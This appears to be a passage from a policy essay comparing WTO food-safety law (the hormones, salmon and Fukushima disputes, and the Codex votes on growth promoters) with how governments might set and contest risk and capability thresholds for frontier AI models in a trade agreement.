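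The EU (then the European Communities) had banned beef from cattle given growth hormones. The United States and Canada pointed to three things it treated more leniently, including the hormones that occur naturally in food. The WTO panel noted that eggs and broccoli can contain more of these hormones than treated beef does, and it found the difference in regulation arbitrary. The Appellate Body disagreed, because limiting natural hormones would require a government to intervene absurdly in what people eat.

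Another was medical use of the same hormones on farms, and the Appellate Body accepted this difference too. Vets treat individual sick animals occasionally and keep records, whereas growth promotion means dosing whole herds for most of their lives, which is much harder to control.

The third comparison went against the EU. The EU allowed farmers to feed piglets carbadox, an antimicrobial that also makes them grow faster and is known to cause cancer by damaging genes. It had a no-residue rule for the hormones but no limit for carbadox residues. It offered seven justifications, among them that carbadox isn't a hormone and that hardly any of it reaches the consumer. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the difference was unjustifiable.

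Even so, the WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding that the EU had broken Article 5.5. The panel had relied heavily on the size of the gap between no residues and unlimited residues, by analogy with tax cases in which a large enough tax difference shows that a government is favouring home products. The Appellate Body rejected the analogy because a higher tax on foreign goods inevitably helps their domestic competitors, while a stricter health rule does not necessarily do so. European farmers could not use the hormones either, and there was evidence of real public alarm about cancer and black-market veterinary drugs.

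Later in 1998, a similar argument succeeded against Australia, which had banned fresh, chilled and frozen salmon caught in the Pacific. Australia said the fish might bring in diseases and called its policy "very conservative", but it let in herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which the panel found to be at least as risky. The Appellate Body held that two products are comparable if they share a risk of even one disease. It upheld the panel's conclusion, based on several signs taken together, that the ban was a disguised trade restriction.

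| Sign | Australian salmon | European hormones |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leniency towards a similar risk | Yes, for bait herring and ornamental fish | Yes, for carbadox |
| Large gap between the rules | Yes, a ban against entry often without controls | Yes, no residues against unlimited residues |
| No adequate risk assessment | Yes, and the Appellate Body counted it | Yes, but the Appellate Body did not count it here |
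| Unexplained change of mind | Yes, a 1995 draft report favoured conditional imports and the 1996 final report opposed them | None established |
| Home producers face the same rule | Doubtful, as Australia seemed not to control the movement of salmon inside the country | Yes, the ban covered European farmers |
| Disguised restriction? | Yes | No |

The evidence for the third row is mixed. In the salmon case, the Appellate Body called the lack of a proper risk assessment a strong indication that a government's real aim is to restrict trade. Earlier the same year, it had found that no adequate risk assessment supported the hormones ban, but had still accepted that the ban was sincere. The last two signs therefore seem to separate the cases better than the first three. They also bear most directly on motive, since a government that binds its own producers makes them share the burden of its caution.

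The EU still lost the hormones case under Article 5.1 because it lacked that risk assessment. *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines* (Taylor, 2000) recounts that Australia lifted its ban in July 1999. Canada promptly challenged the rules that replaced it.

### Like risks in AI

Suppose a government blocks a foreign model because it can automate attacks on well-defended networks, while a domestic developer keeps selling a model with the same test results. The two models are comparable for cyber risk even if only one could also help with biological weapons, just as sharing one disease was enough to make the fish comparable. A tribunal could then look for the signs in the table by asking for the government's assessment of both models, checking whether officials had recommended approval and then changed their minds without explanation, and comparing the safeguards on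 the two models.

The American withdrawal order of June 2026 applied to an American company, Anthropic, so it was probably not meant to protect local industry from foreign rivals. An equal-treatment rule would not have helped Anthropic if it thought the order excessive, because the rule tests for bias, not whether a government has overreacted.

Open-weight models are a harder case. A developer that hosts its model can monitor its use and cut off abusers, but it can't take back weights it has published. Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier on the harm a model would do. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and open weights can count as more than 1, because users can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. A stricter rule for open weights is therefore not arbitrary in itself. The EU likewise had a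 stricter rule for hormones used in feedlots than for the same hormones used by vets, where the scale and degree of control were different.

The size of the difference is open to dispute, though, because the evidence for those multipliers is the weakest part of the model. And if one country's companies mostly publish weights while another's mostly host their models, a rule against open weights will fall mainly on the first country's companies. A government could answer suspicion of protectionism by applying the rule to its own open-weight developers and setting a threshold for each kind of release that reflects the extra exposure. A complete ban on open weights with no rule for hosted models would look more like Australia's salmon policy.

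Rules based on a developer's nationality cause the most friction. *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026) reports that China objected at the WTO in May to a draft EU law that would let the EU designate certain countries as cybersecurity risks. China wants the EU to delete or rewrite the categories of "high-risk suppliers" and "non-technical risks", according to Third World Network. A non-technical risk, such as a foreign government's power over a supplier, would not show up in any test of the product. Governments will have the same worry about AI models, and it isn't always a pretext. An agreement could allow for such concerns by requiring a government to name the risk and apply the same reasoning to every supplier in that position.

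An AI agreement could treat the common minimum as the SPS Agreement treats international standards, presuming that a government acts lawfully if it applies the minimum equally to domestic and foreign models. It could reserve the equal-treatment test for rules that go beyond the minimum.

### What trade law can already reach

Trade law may already limit how strict some AI laws can be. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers product rules, voluntary standards and the procedures for checking that products comply. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) explains that these must not discriminate unjustifiably or create unnecessary obstacles to trade. A government must notify the other members of a draft rule that will affect their trade and departs from international standards. If bilateral talks don't satisfy them, they can raise a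 "specific trade concern" in the agreement's committee. Like the SPS Agreement, this agreement limits strictness but doesn't require any government to regulate.

The TBT Agreement applies to trade in goods, so how much AI it covers is uncertain. A medical scanner containing AI is a good, but a chatbot that answers from a data centre abroad looks more like a service, and WTO members have not agreed whether the existing agreements cover digital products. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, the Korean trade official 고 (2026) raises the same difficulty about the EU AI Act's compulsory checks on high-risk systems. The TBT Agreement's drafters had tangible products with fixed properties in mind, whereas an AI system is partly a service and keeps changing after a regulator has checked it. Most frontier models reach their users online, so the agreement is least likely to cover the laws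 that set compute and capability thresholds.

Governments have still raised concerns about digital technology, including AI, in the committee, as da Fonseca Azevedo notes. At its 100th meeting, in November 2026, the committee discussed 79 trade concerns and adopted guidelines to help members share information voluntarily, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). The WTO singled out two emerging topics, 3D printing and data standards. China's complaint about the EU's cybersecurity plans is closer to the AI problem, but China took it to the WTO's services council.

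Committees of this kind cost little to run, and they let a government object while a rule is still a draft. The WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) reports that 35 percent of the 241 concerns raised in the Goods Council between 1995 and May 2026 had been fully or partially resolved. The figure doesn't show how many would have been resolved without the discussion. A committee is a sensible place to start for AI rules, which governments will revise often and may be unwilling to defend before a tribunal.

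### Accepting another party's tests

Two governments can seek the same protection by different means. Suppose the island requires a hot-water dip for mangoes, and an exporting country chills its fruit for weeks instead. Under Article 4 of the SPS Agreement, the island must accept the chilling as equivalent if the exporter "objectively demonstrates" that it achieves the island's level of protection. The exporter must also give the island's inspectors reasonable access on request. For product rules, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires only that a government give "positive consideration" to accepting another government's rules as equivalent.

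For AI, equivalence would save developers from taking different tests in every country, and it would let governments improve their own methods without breaking the agreement. Suppose country A relies on experts who spend a week trying to misuse a model, and country B runs automated hacking exercises. Both could test the same 40 models. If A's experts judge 10 of them dangerous and B's exercises identify those 10 and three more, A has good reason to accept B's results. If B's exercises miss one of the 10, B hasn't shown that its tests are equivalent. The countries would have to repeat the comparison as models change, because a test that caught last year's dangerous models may miss next year's.

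Secrecy is the main obstacle. Companies often rely on private tests, as Anterola and colleagues point out, and a government may classify its own. Publishing a test can also make it less useful, since developers can train their models to pass it. MIRI's draft treaty keeps test details secret by default and lets its technical body share summaries. Countries A and B could do something similar by exchanging verdicts on the same models without sharing their test questions.

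Country B also has to know what level of protection it must match. If A says only that models must be "safe", no result from B's exercises could show that they provide enough protection. In the second hormones case, the WTO Appellate Body repeated that a government need not state its level of protection in numbers, but may not leave it so vague that others cannot apply the agreement's rules to it.

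## Separating the protection wanted from the number that delivers it

South Korea came close to that limit on vagueness in a dispute with Japan over fish caught near Fukushima. It had described the protection it wanted partly in words and partly with a number. A WTO panel checked Japan's proposal against the number, but in 2019 the Appellate Body overturned the result because the panel had not settled how to treat the words. AI thresholds also mix figures with phrases such as "sufficiently minimize", so they can cause the same problem.

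### The level, the rule and the line between them

Kazuhito Yamashita's *Did Tokyo lose to Seoul in the WTO's ruling* (Canon Institute for Global Studies, 2019) uses a graph to explain the SPS Agreement's distinction between the level of protection a government wants and the limit that achieves it. The vertical axis shows risk, such as one death per 10,000 people or one per 100 million. The horizontal axis shows how much of a hazard, such as a pesticide residue, people take in. Scientists work out the rising line that connects the two. The government picks its level of protection on the vertical axis and reads the matching residue limit off the horizontal one.

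A government needs scientific evidence for its estimate of how much harm each dose causes, but not for its choice of how much harm to accept. Two governments with different residue limits may have made different estimates or different choices, and toxicologists can help only with the estimates.

The WTO Appellate Body's *Korea* (2019), its report on the Fukushima dispute, describes the level of protection a government wants as an objective and the measure as the instrument for reaching it. Governments have an obligation as well as a right to set that level. A panel normally gives weight to the government's own account of its level, especially if the government stated it precisely before adopting the measure and has been consistent since. If the government's account falls short on these points, the panel may work out the level from all the evidence, including the protection that the existing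 measure provides.

### Looking for a less restrictive rule

The level of protection matters most under Article 5.6, which bars governments from restricting trade more than necessary. The complaining government has to propose an alternative measure and show that it is available, achieves the defending government's own level of protection, and restricts trade significantly less. The alternative is used only to judge the existing measure, so a defending government that loses may comply in some other way.

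Suppose exporters send the mango island a million mangoes a year, one in 1,000 carries live eggs, and the hot-water dip misses one infested mango in 10,000. That leaves 0.1 infested mangoes a year. If one in ten of those would start an outbreak, the island can expect about one outbreak a century. If the island accepts one outbreak in 50 years, it must give up its ban because the dip does better than that, but if it accepts only one in 200 years, it can keep the ban, at least against this proposal. If it has said only that it wants the risk to be "very low", the panel has to decide whether once a century is very low, and so partly chooses the island's level of protection for it.

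Complainants have found Article 5.6 hard to use. Yamashita counts three Article 5.6 claims that reached the Appellate Body by 2008, one of which succeeded. All eight claims that a government had no proper risk assessment succeeded.

### Fish from Fukushima

After the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Korea tightened its rules on Japanese food. It required extra tests on most foods in 2011 and banned pollock and cod from certain prefectures in 2012. In 2013 it extended the tests to fish and livestock products and banned 28 fishery products from eight prefectures. Japan complained that the rules restricted trade more than necessary and discriminated against its food. It did not argue that Korea lacked scientific evidence or a risk assessment.

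Korea told the panel that it wanted to keep radioactivity in its people's food

- at the levels that exist in the ordinary environment, without a major nuclear accident;
- "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard principle in radiation protection known as ALARA; and
- below a dose of 1 millisievert (mSv) a year.

Japan proposed a single alternative to all the Korean rules, which was to test for caesium and reject any product with more than 100 becquerels per kilogram (Bq/kg). A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, so it measures how radioactive the fish is, while a millisievert (mSv) measures the dose to the person who eats it. To convert becquerels to millisieverts, an assessor multiplies the becquerels per kilogram by the kilograms eaten and by the dose each becquerel delivers. Japan estimated that its test would keep the yearly dose to at most 0.8 mSv, or 0.94 mSv in the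 worst case.

The conversion depends heavily on what the assessor assumes people eat. Codex, the international food standards body, also works to 1 mSv a year, yet its caesium limit is ten times the limit used by Japan and Korea.

### Why the panel thought the test was enough

Korea already used the 100 Bq/kg limit for caesium and tested samples from every Japanese consignment, so the panel readily found that Japan's proposed alternative was available and less restrictive than a ban. The argument was about whether it achieved Korea's level of protection.

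The panel first asked whether caesium could stand in for the other radioactive substances. The reactors had released far more caesium than strontium or plutonium, and the panel's experts agreed that Japan's test results were statistically sound. Food with less than 100 Bq/kg of caesium contained the other substances at levels below the Codex limits. Korea had raised the possibility of further leaks, but the experts said that the relevant measurements were those in the food itself, and that monitoring would detect a major new release fairly quickly.

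It then calculated that even a person who ate only Japanese food would receive less than 1 mSv a year. In practice, Korean consumers would receive a much lower dose, since Japanese products had made up only 0.37 percent of the Korean food market before the accident.

The panel had understandable reasons for treating 1 mSv as decisive. Korea had said that it adopted the figure "to quantify the highest radiation exposure it is willing to accept", and it applied the same limit to food in general. The international bodies that set the figure had also already taken ALARA and ordinary background radiation into account. On this view, a product that meets the 1 mSv limit also meets the other two aims.

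The panel's findings also depended on the date. The panel found too little data to show that the caesium test would have been enough in 2011, or for the pollock and cod that Korea banned in 2012. It therefore concluded that Korea had not broken Article 5.6 by adopting those rules, but had broken it later by keeping them after the data improved. It found the 2013 rules excessive from the start, except for cod from two prefectures where Japan itself still restricted sales.

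### Why the Appellate Body reversed it

The WTO Appellate Body objected that the panel had accepted all three parts of Korea's description of the protection it wanted, then tested Japan's proposal against only one. The Appellate Body did not question the measurements. A dose of 0.8 mSv is below 1 mSv, but the panel never said whether it was also as low as reasonably achievable, or equal to what people would get in the ordinary environment.

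The panel could have avoided the error by comparing the caesium test with every part of Korea's level. Alternatively, it could have ruled, with reasons, that the wording about ALARA and the ordinary environment was too imprecise to count, or that the 1 mSv limit already covered it. It had material for such a ruling. It had noted that Korea produced no evidence of having held this level before the dispute began, and its experts did not recognise Korea's definition of the "ordinary environment". But after mentioning these doubts, it adopted Korea's wording anyway.

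The Appellate Body also reversed the finding of discrimination. Article 2.3 of the SPS Agreement forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries where similar conditions prevail, and the panel had found conditions similar because food from Japan and elsewhere had similarly low contamination. The Appellate Body said the panel should also have considered the environment the food came from, since a recent accident nearby can affect a product's potential to be contaminated.

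That left open the main questions of whether Korea's level could be reduced to a dose below 1 mSv and whether ALARA can be part of a level of protection at all. The Appellate Body did not find the import bans lawful either. Korea lost on a smaller point, that it had not published its rules in enough detail, but the bans stayed. Brewster and Fischer (2021), in *Fishy SPS Measures?*, call Korea's victory procedural and blame the Appellate Body's lack of power to find facts, which lets a government win because a panel made a mistake. Yamashita points out that the Appellate Body also can't send a case back to the panel. Hamada and Ishikawa (2019), in *Are Korea's Import Bans on Japanese Foods Based on Scientific Principles?*, think it could still have completed the analysis using the panel's findings and the uncontested facts.

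People who set up a tribunal for AI thresholds could easily fix this by letting the appeal body send a case back with instructions. That power would matter more for AI than for fish, because a new panel starting from scratch would probably be judging a model the developer had already replaced.

### Can anyone test a level that has no number?

Critics of the ruling blame Korea's wording. The legal scholar Tsuyoshi Kawase, whom Yamashita quotes, suspects the Appellate Body wanted the panel to say outright that the two verbal elements added nothing to the 1 mSv limit. Yamashita doubts a government could base a risk assessment on such a vague level of protection. Hamada and Ishikawa think the number should govern, as is usual in radiation protection.

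The case law is more accepting of protection levels stated in words. In a dispute over American rules on foot-and-mouth disease, which Hamada and Ishikawa cite, a panel worked with a level "somewhere between low and zero risk". This is vague, but the panel also placed it above the protection that the international animal-health code provides, so a panel can reject any alternative that does no better than the code.

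Governments also have a sensible reason to want ALARA, because the usual model of radiation and cancer assumes that no dose is guaranteed to be harmless. A government that accepts a limit of 1 mSv may still prefer 0.1 mSv if the reduction costs very little, and a limit alone doesn't include that preference.

ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") describes an effort rather than an outcome. The panel had evidence that it is "an obligation of means, and not an obligation of results". If it is part of the level of protection, Article 5.6 has almost no effect. A ban on Japanese fish is achievable and cuts the dose from those fish to zero. Any alternative that lets in some caesium will therefore appear to allow more than the lowest achievable dose, unless "reasonably" takes account of what the ban costs fishermen and consumers. Korea did not specify in its description whose costs counted.

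A level of protection stated in words can still be tested, but the words have to give the tribunal something to compare. "Safer than the international standard" does that, but "as low as reasonably achievable" needs a rule for weighing the costs. The "reasonably achievable" standard would work better as a separate duty on the government or the company to keep looking for cheap improvements.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

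For AI, a risk threshold is the counterpart of the level of protection, because it sets how much harm is too much. The restrictions on a model are the measure. A capability threshold lies between the two, because it marks the level of ability at which the restrictions begin.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, give the general form of a risk threshold: the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to say how much risk is acceptable.

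Companies have mostly written the middle part and left out the level of protection they want. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it adds, so the same model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

When a capability threshold has no stated level of protection behind it, the way it is applied can also drift from its wording. Anthropic had a threshold for models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams to make novel biological or chemical weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company wrote in April 2026 that, if the threshold was read literally, its model Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave such help. It still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the danger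 it had in mind. That may well be right, but a foreign government would have had no way to check it, since the threshold did not describe that danger. Under a treaty, a tribunal would face the Korean problem of a practice that does not match the wording.

A treaty could use both kinds of threshold. Each party would declare a risk threshold, which others could not challenge, and a capability threshold would determine when restrictions on developers start. If another government thought the restrictions excessive, it could propose lighter ones and try to show that they still met the declared risk threshold. This would require someone to be able to estimate the harm expected under a given restriction.

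### From a dollar limit to a release condition

Anterola and colleagues offer a method for cyberattacks. They divide the attacks into ten types, or pathways, from password phishing to sabotage of critical infrastructure. For each one,

expected yearly harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

The harm due to AI is this figure with the model minus the figure without it, summed over the pathways. They then multiply the sum by their factor for the release condition, which is 1 for public access.

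For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm from each success. They suppose that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 10 percent more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60 percent of these would succeed, a rate they take from a test on a simulated network. That gives

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

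Phishing adds more harm because there is so much of it. If there are 80 million attempts a year, the model adds 16 million, and 12 percent of those added attempts succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year. All ten pathways together total $67.9 billion a year under public access.

Suppose government A will accept up to $1 billion a year of extra harm from a model, and government B up to $500 million. Each divides its limit by the harm under public access to find how much of that exposure it can allow:

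- Government A: $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 1.5 percent
- Government B: $0.5 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 0.74 percent

Now a developer proposes to sell the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, and auditors find that this leaves 1 percent of the exposure that public access would create. The expected harm is $679 million a year. A allows the sale and B refuses it, although they agree on every test and estimate. B could allow it too if the developer tightened its checks enough to cut the remaining exposure by about a quarter.

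The estimates also show when the difference between A and B has no practical effect. These are the figures for each release condition, with the range that results from uncertainty about how much cybercrime there is already:

| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with public access | Extra harm a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | 200% | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
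| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 100% | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | About 58% | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Trusted customers only | About 0.5% | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Almost none | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

On the central figures, both governments would refuse the first three and accept the last two. They could avoid arguing over $1 billion or $500 million unless a developer proposed something in the narrow range between 0.74 and 1.5 percent.

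### What changes if the inputs are wrong

Anterola and colleagues based nearly all of these inputs on their own priors, or starting guesses, and they warn against using the figures for release decisions without independent checks. Some errors matter more than others.

**The amount of existing cybercrime** is the best-supported input. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) put the worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every dollar figure in the model is proportional to this amount. At $1 trillion, the exposure that A and B can allow halves to 0.74 and 0.37 percent. Trusted access then causes $0.63 billion of harm, which A accepts and B doesn't. At $100 billion, they can allow 7.4 and 3.7 percent, and they again agree on every condition in the table.

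The multipliers for restricting access to trusted customers range from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals to 0.09 for state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate buyers. These multipliers are unsourced. If a trusted-access scheme leaked 1.6 times as much as assumed, it would exceed B's limit, and at just over three times the assumed amount it would exceed A's. An auditor could easily find an error of that size, so the verdict on trusted access is weak.

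The model includes the help AI gives attackers but not the help it gives defenders. About 73 percent of the harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes, where the authors judge AI defences to be most mature. If defenders prevented all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain. A could then allow about 5.5 percent of public exposure and B about 2.7 percent, so neither could accept public access.

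The calculation counts only extra attacks, so it leaves out criminals who would have attacked anyway but succeed more often with the model's help. If the model raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10 to 12 percent, that would add another $16 billion.

By these figures, a model that failed every attempt at the simulated network test would still cause $49.9 billion of extra harm a year under public access, because the test affects only the estimate for attacks on large companies. A government that took its $1 billion limit literally would have to withdraw much weaker models that people already use. It seems likelier that the guesses about phishing and email fraud are too high than that those models really cause tens of billions of dollars of crime. Either way, the total does little to distinguish a dangerous new model from last year's.

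The Anterola team therefore limits its firm claim to public access, where its estimates exceed $1 billion across the whole range. Its proposed minimum threshold for companies is a capability threshold, which depends on whether a model can complete the simulated attack at all, not on the dollar figures. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. For now, a tribunal could use estimates like these to reject a proposal that misses a government's level by a factor of 50, but not one that misses it by a factor of two.

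### Stating the level for AI

Even a limit in dollars can be ambiguous. The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, and they warn that a total above $1 billion does not mean that any one incident would cause that much damage. A treaty would have to specify whether its limit applies to a single incident or a yearly total. It would also have to specify whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them combined, since ten models that each stay just under $1 billion could together cause nearly $10 billion of harm. Finally, it would have to specify whose losses count, because the SPS Agreement defines a government's level by the protection it wants within its own territory, whereas the cyber estimates cover the whole world.

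The words that accompany a numerical limit also matter. Suppose a government declares that it will keep AI-enabled cybercrime at the level that existed before advanced AI, as low as reasonably achievable, and below $1 billion a year. A foreign developer offers trusted access to its model, with estimated losses from cybercrime of $320 million a year. That is well under the limit but more than nothing, and refusing the model altogether would be safer still. The government could therefore keep refusing it, just as Korea kept refusing fish that passed its own caesium limit.

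One extra sentence in the treaty would prevent this. It would say that when a party states its level in both words and figures, a proposal that meets the figure meets the level, unless the party has said beforehand what further result it requires and how to measure it. The treaty could also require each party to file its level with the other parties before it restricts any model, which would stop governments from writing one only when a case reaches the tribunal. A government that wants continuous improvement could still require developers to review their safeguards every six months, as part of the measure.

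The level of protection a government files may differ from the one it applies in practice. Suppose B, with its $500 million limit, lets a domestic developer offer an equally capable model to the public with safety filters. On the central estimates, that would cause $39.3 billion of harm a year, nearly 80 times what B says it will accept. The Fukushima ruling would let a tribunal treat this as evidence of the level B actually applies. The tribunal would have to state that level and explain how it reached it before testing a foreign developer's offer against it.

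## Choosing who sets the number

Each party to an AI agreement could file its own level of protection, but somebody would still have to write the common capability thresholds. For food safety, governments gave the equivalent job to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO) founded in 1963. The commission's 188 members represent over 99 percent of the world's population, according to *Trade and Food Standards* (FAO and WTO, 2017). Its standards are advisory until a country writes them into its own law.

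### From a harmless dose to a legal limit

Codex divides the work between scientists and governments. For veterinary drugs, the scientists are independent experts on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA). They look for the highest dose that caused no effect in the most sensitive study, then divide it by a safety factor to get a daily intake they consider harmless. Government delegates draft residue limits on that basis, and the full Commission decides whether to adopt them.

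Suppose a new drug makes cattle leaner. In the key study, animals that received 100 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight a day showed no effect, while those on higher doses did. People may be more sensitive than the animals, and some people are more sensitive than others, so the experts divide by 10 for each possibility:

100 µg ÷ (10 × 10) = 1 µg per kilogram of body weight a day

A person who weighs 60 kg can therefore take in 60 µg a day. The next step is to check that people who eat meat from treated cattle would stay below that. Suppose the proposed residue limits are the ones Codex adopted for a real drug, ractopamine. According to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012), these are 10 µg per kilogram in muscle (ordinary meat), 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Somebody who ate 300 g of meat, 100 g of liver and 50 g of kidney in a day, all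 at the limit, would take in

(0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 40) + (0.05 × 90) = 11.5 µg

which is about a fifth of the safe amount.

The calculation depends on judgements as well as measurements. If the experts had thought the study too small to trust and divided by 1,000 instead of 100, the safe intake would be 6 µg a day, and the same limits would allow nearly twice that. The calculation also depends on assumptions about diet. The American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents the United States there, reports that JECFA said a separate limit for lung might be needed if people in China eat a lot of it. If lung from treated animals contained 500 µg per kilogram, eating 100 g would add 50 µg and push the total just over the safe intake of 60 µg.

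### What the SPS Agreement did to Codex

Codex standards gained legal weight in 1995, when the SPS Agreement made them its benchmarks for food. In the first hormones case, the WTO Appellate Body ruled that a country's rule can be "based on" a Codex standard without giving the same level of protection. This reversed the panel, which had read "based on" to mean the same as "conform to". The Appellate Body reasoned that the treaty uses the two phrases in different places, so the negotiators presumably meant different things by them, and that it treats common standards as a goal for the future. The panel's reading would also have made Codex's recommendations binding, and the Appellate Body would not lightly assume that sovereign states had agreed to that.

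A government that is considering the ractopamine limits therefore has three lawful options:

- It can copy all of them into its law. Its rule then conforms to the standard, and the SPS Agreement presumes that it is lawful, although another government may still try to prove otherwise.
- It can copy the limits for muscle and liver and write its own for kidney. Its rule is then based on the standard. It gets no presumption, but a complaining government still has to make the opening case against it.
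- It can ban the drug because it wants more protection than the standard gives. The Appellate Body called this "an autonomous right", whereas the panel had treated it as an exception and made the EU prove that it qualified.

A government that takes the third option still needs a risk assessment. The EU had argued that it could avoid one because Article 3.3 accepts a "scientific justification" as an alternative to the procedure in Article 5. The Appellate Body concluded that both routes require a risk assessment, and conceded that the difference between them may be "more apparent than real". But the government can rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation. A country with no toxicologists of its own can therefore ban a drug based on its neighbour's research. An AI agreement should copy this rule, since few governments can test an advanced model themselves.

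Governments don't have to adopt a Codex limit, but the limit largely determines which of them have to defend themselves in a dispute. Exporters understood this. When Codex adopted the ractopamine limits, Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork* explained that the limits would make it easier for the United States to challenge China, the EU and Taiwan, which tolerated no residue.

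### Three contested votes

Codex tries to decide by consensus. If the chair finds that there is none, the members can vote, and a simple majority is enough, as a chairperson's letter from the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2022) explained. Growth promoters, drugs that make healthy animals grow faster or leaner, have led to some of the most bitter votes:

| Drug | Year | For | Against | Abstained | Support among votes cast |
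|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five growth hormones | 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% |
| Ractopamine | 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% |
| Zilpaterol | 2023 | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% |

The Codex Alimentarius Commission took up the hormones in the SPS Agreement's first year. According to its record of the session, Spain, speaking for the EU's members, proposed postponing the decision because the European Community was about to hold a scientific conference on the subject. The motion failed by 28 votes to 31, and would have passed if two governments had switched sides. The United States then requested a secret ballot, and a majority agreed. In that ballot, the Commission adopted the limits with the support of fewer than half of the 69 delegations taking part. The Community's observer protested that a secret ballot contradicted Codex's commitment to transparency, and warned that the Community might rethink its participation.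 The Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Spain distanced themselves from the warning, and Britain from the whole statement.

At the same session, Codex considered limits for bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that increases cows' milk production. Spain again proposed a delay, and this time won by 33 votes to 31. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had voted against delay on the growth hormones but supported it on BST, while Britain, Iraq and Kenya switched the other way. Twenty years later, after three JECFA assessments of BST, Codex still had not adopted the limits. DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) describes another long debate that ended without a decision.

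The proposed limits on ractopamine took several years to reach a vote. Delegates failed to reach a consensus in 2010 and resumed the argument in 2011, according to the official account reproduced by the University of Reading (2011). That year the United States called for a vote, and delegates disagreed about how to hold one. *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012) reports that they decided by 64 to 54, with 6 abstentions, to use a secret ballot, and then used it to decide whether to vote on the limits at all. The limits passed in 2012, but one government changing sides would have produced a tie.

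Codex took eleven years to adopt limits for zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle, after putting it on JECFA's priority list in 2012 (USDA, *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, 2012). Leprêtre (2024), a food-standards specialist, gives the most detailed account of the final debate. The chair had consulted nearly 90 members to seek a compromise. At the last minute, Britain proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade meat produced with zilpaterol only by mutual agreement. China supported it, but other governments feared that it would create "second class standards", and the lawyers at FAO and WHO generally advise against footnotes about how a standard was adopted. Members then voted by 86 to 51 to move to the final step and by 88 to 49 to adopt the limits.

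Governments that win one vote may lose another. China voted with the United States against delaying the hormone decision in 1995, but opposed the zilpaterol limits in 2023. The United States has also been on the losing side. When Codex adopted a set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16, the American delegation objected that members had not had time to consider the guidelines' legal effects under the WTO agreements, according to another Codex Alimentarius Commission record.

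### What the outvoted governments did

In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the Codex hormone limits were not binding and that the Community's ban, in force since 1988, also covered imported meat (Hansard, 1995). The EU kept the ban even after it lost the hormones case.

After the ractopamine vote, the EU said its law would stay as it was. 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) quotes its complaint that standards meant for everyone "also need to be universally accepted". That October, according to 3tres3 (2012), EU ministers adopted conclusions to the same effect. A draft of these conclusions, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), also proposes ways to avoid another defeat. It says Codex should drop work early when no consensus is in sight, or suspend it at the last step, and notes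 that some delegations wanted any vote to require a large majority. It also urges the EU to get more of its experts onto the FAO and WHO committees and to look for allies before controversial meetings. Some delegations objected to a proposed review of the funding Codex receives.

The reaction to the zilpaterol vote was similar. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023) reports that the EU would keep refusing meat from animals given growth promoters and that Britain pointed to its ban. Russia regretted the lack of consensus. China said this was the second time it had "witnessed the failure of Codex", because members had adopted the standard by voting.

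None of the three votes persuaded the main opponents to accept the drug, but they strengthened exporters' legal position and helped some governments that had no strong view on growth promoters. Leprêtre reports that some developing countries that do not allow zilpaterol wanted a Codex limit so they could check imported meat. A common AI threshold could similarly help governments without a testing institute, even if the most powerful governments rejected it.

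### Separating the experts from the governments

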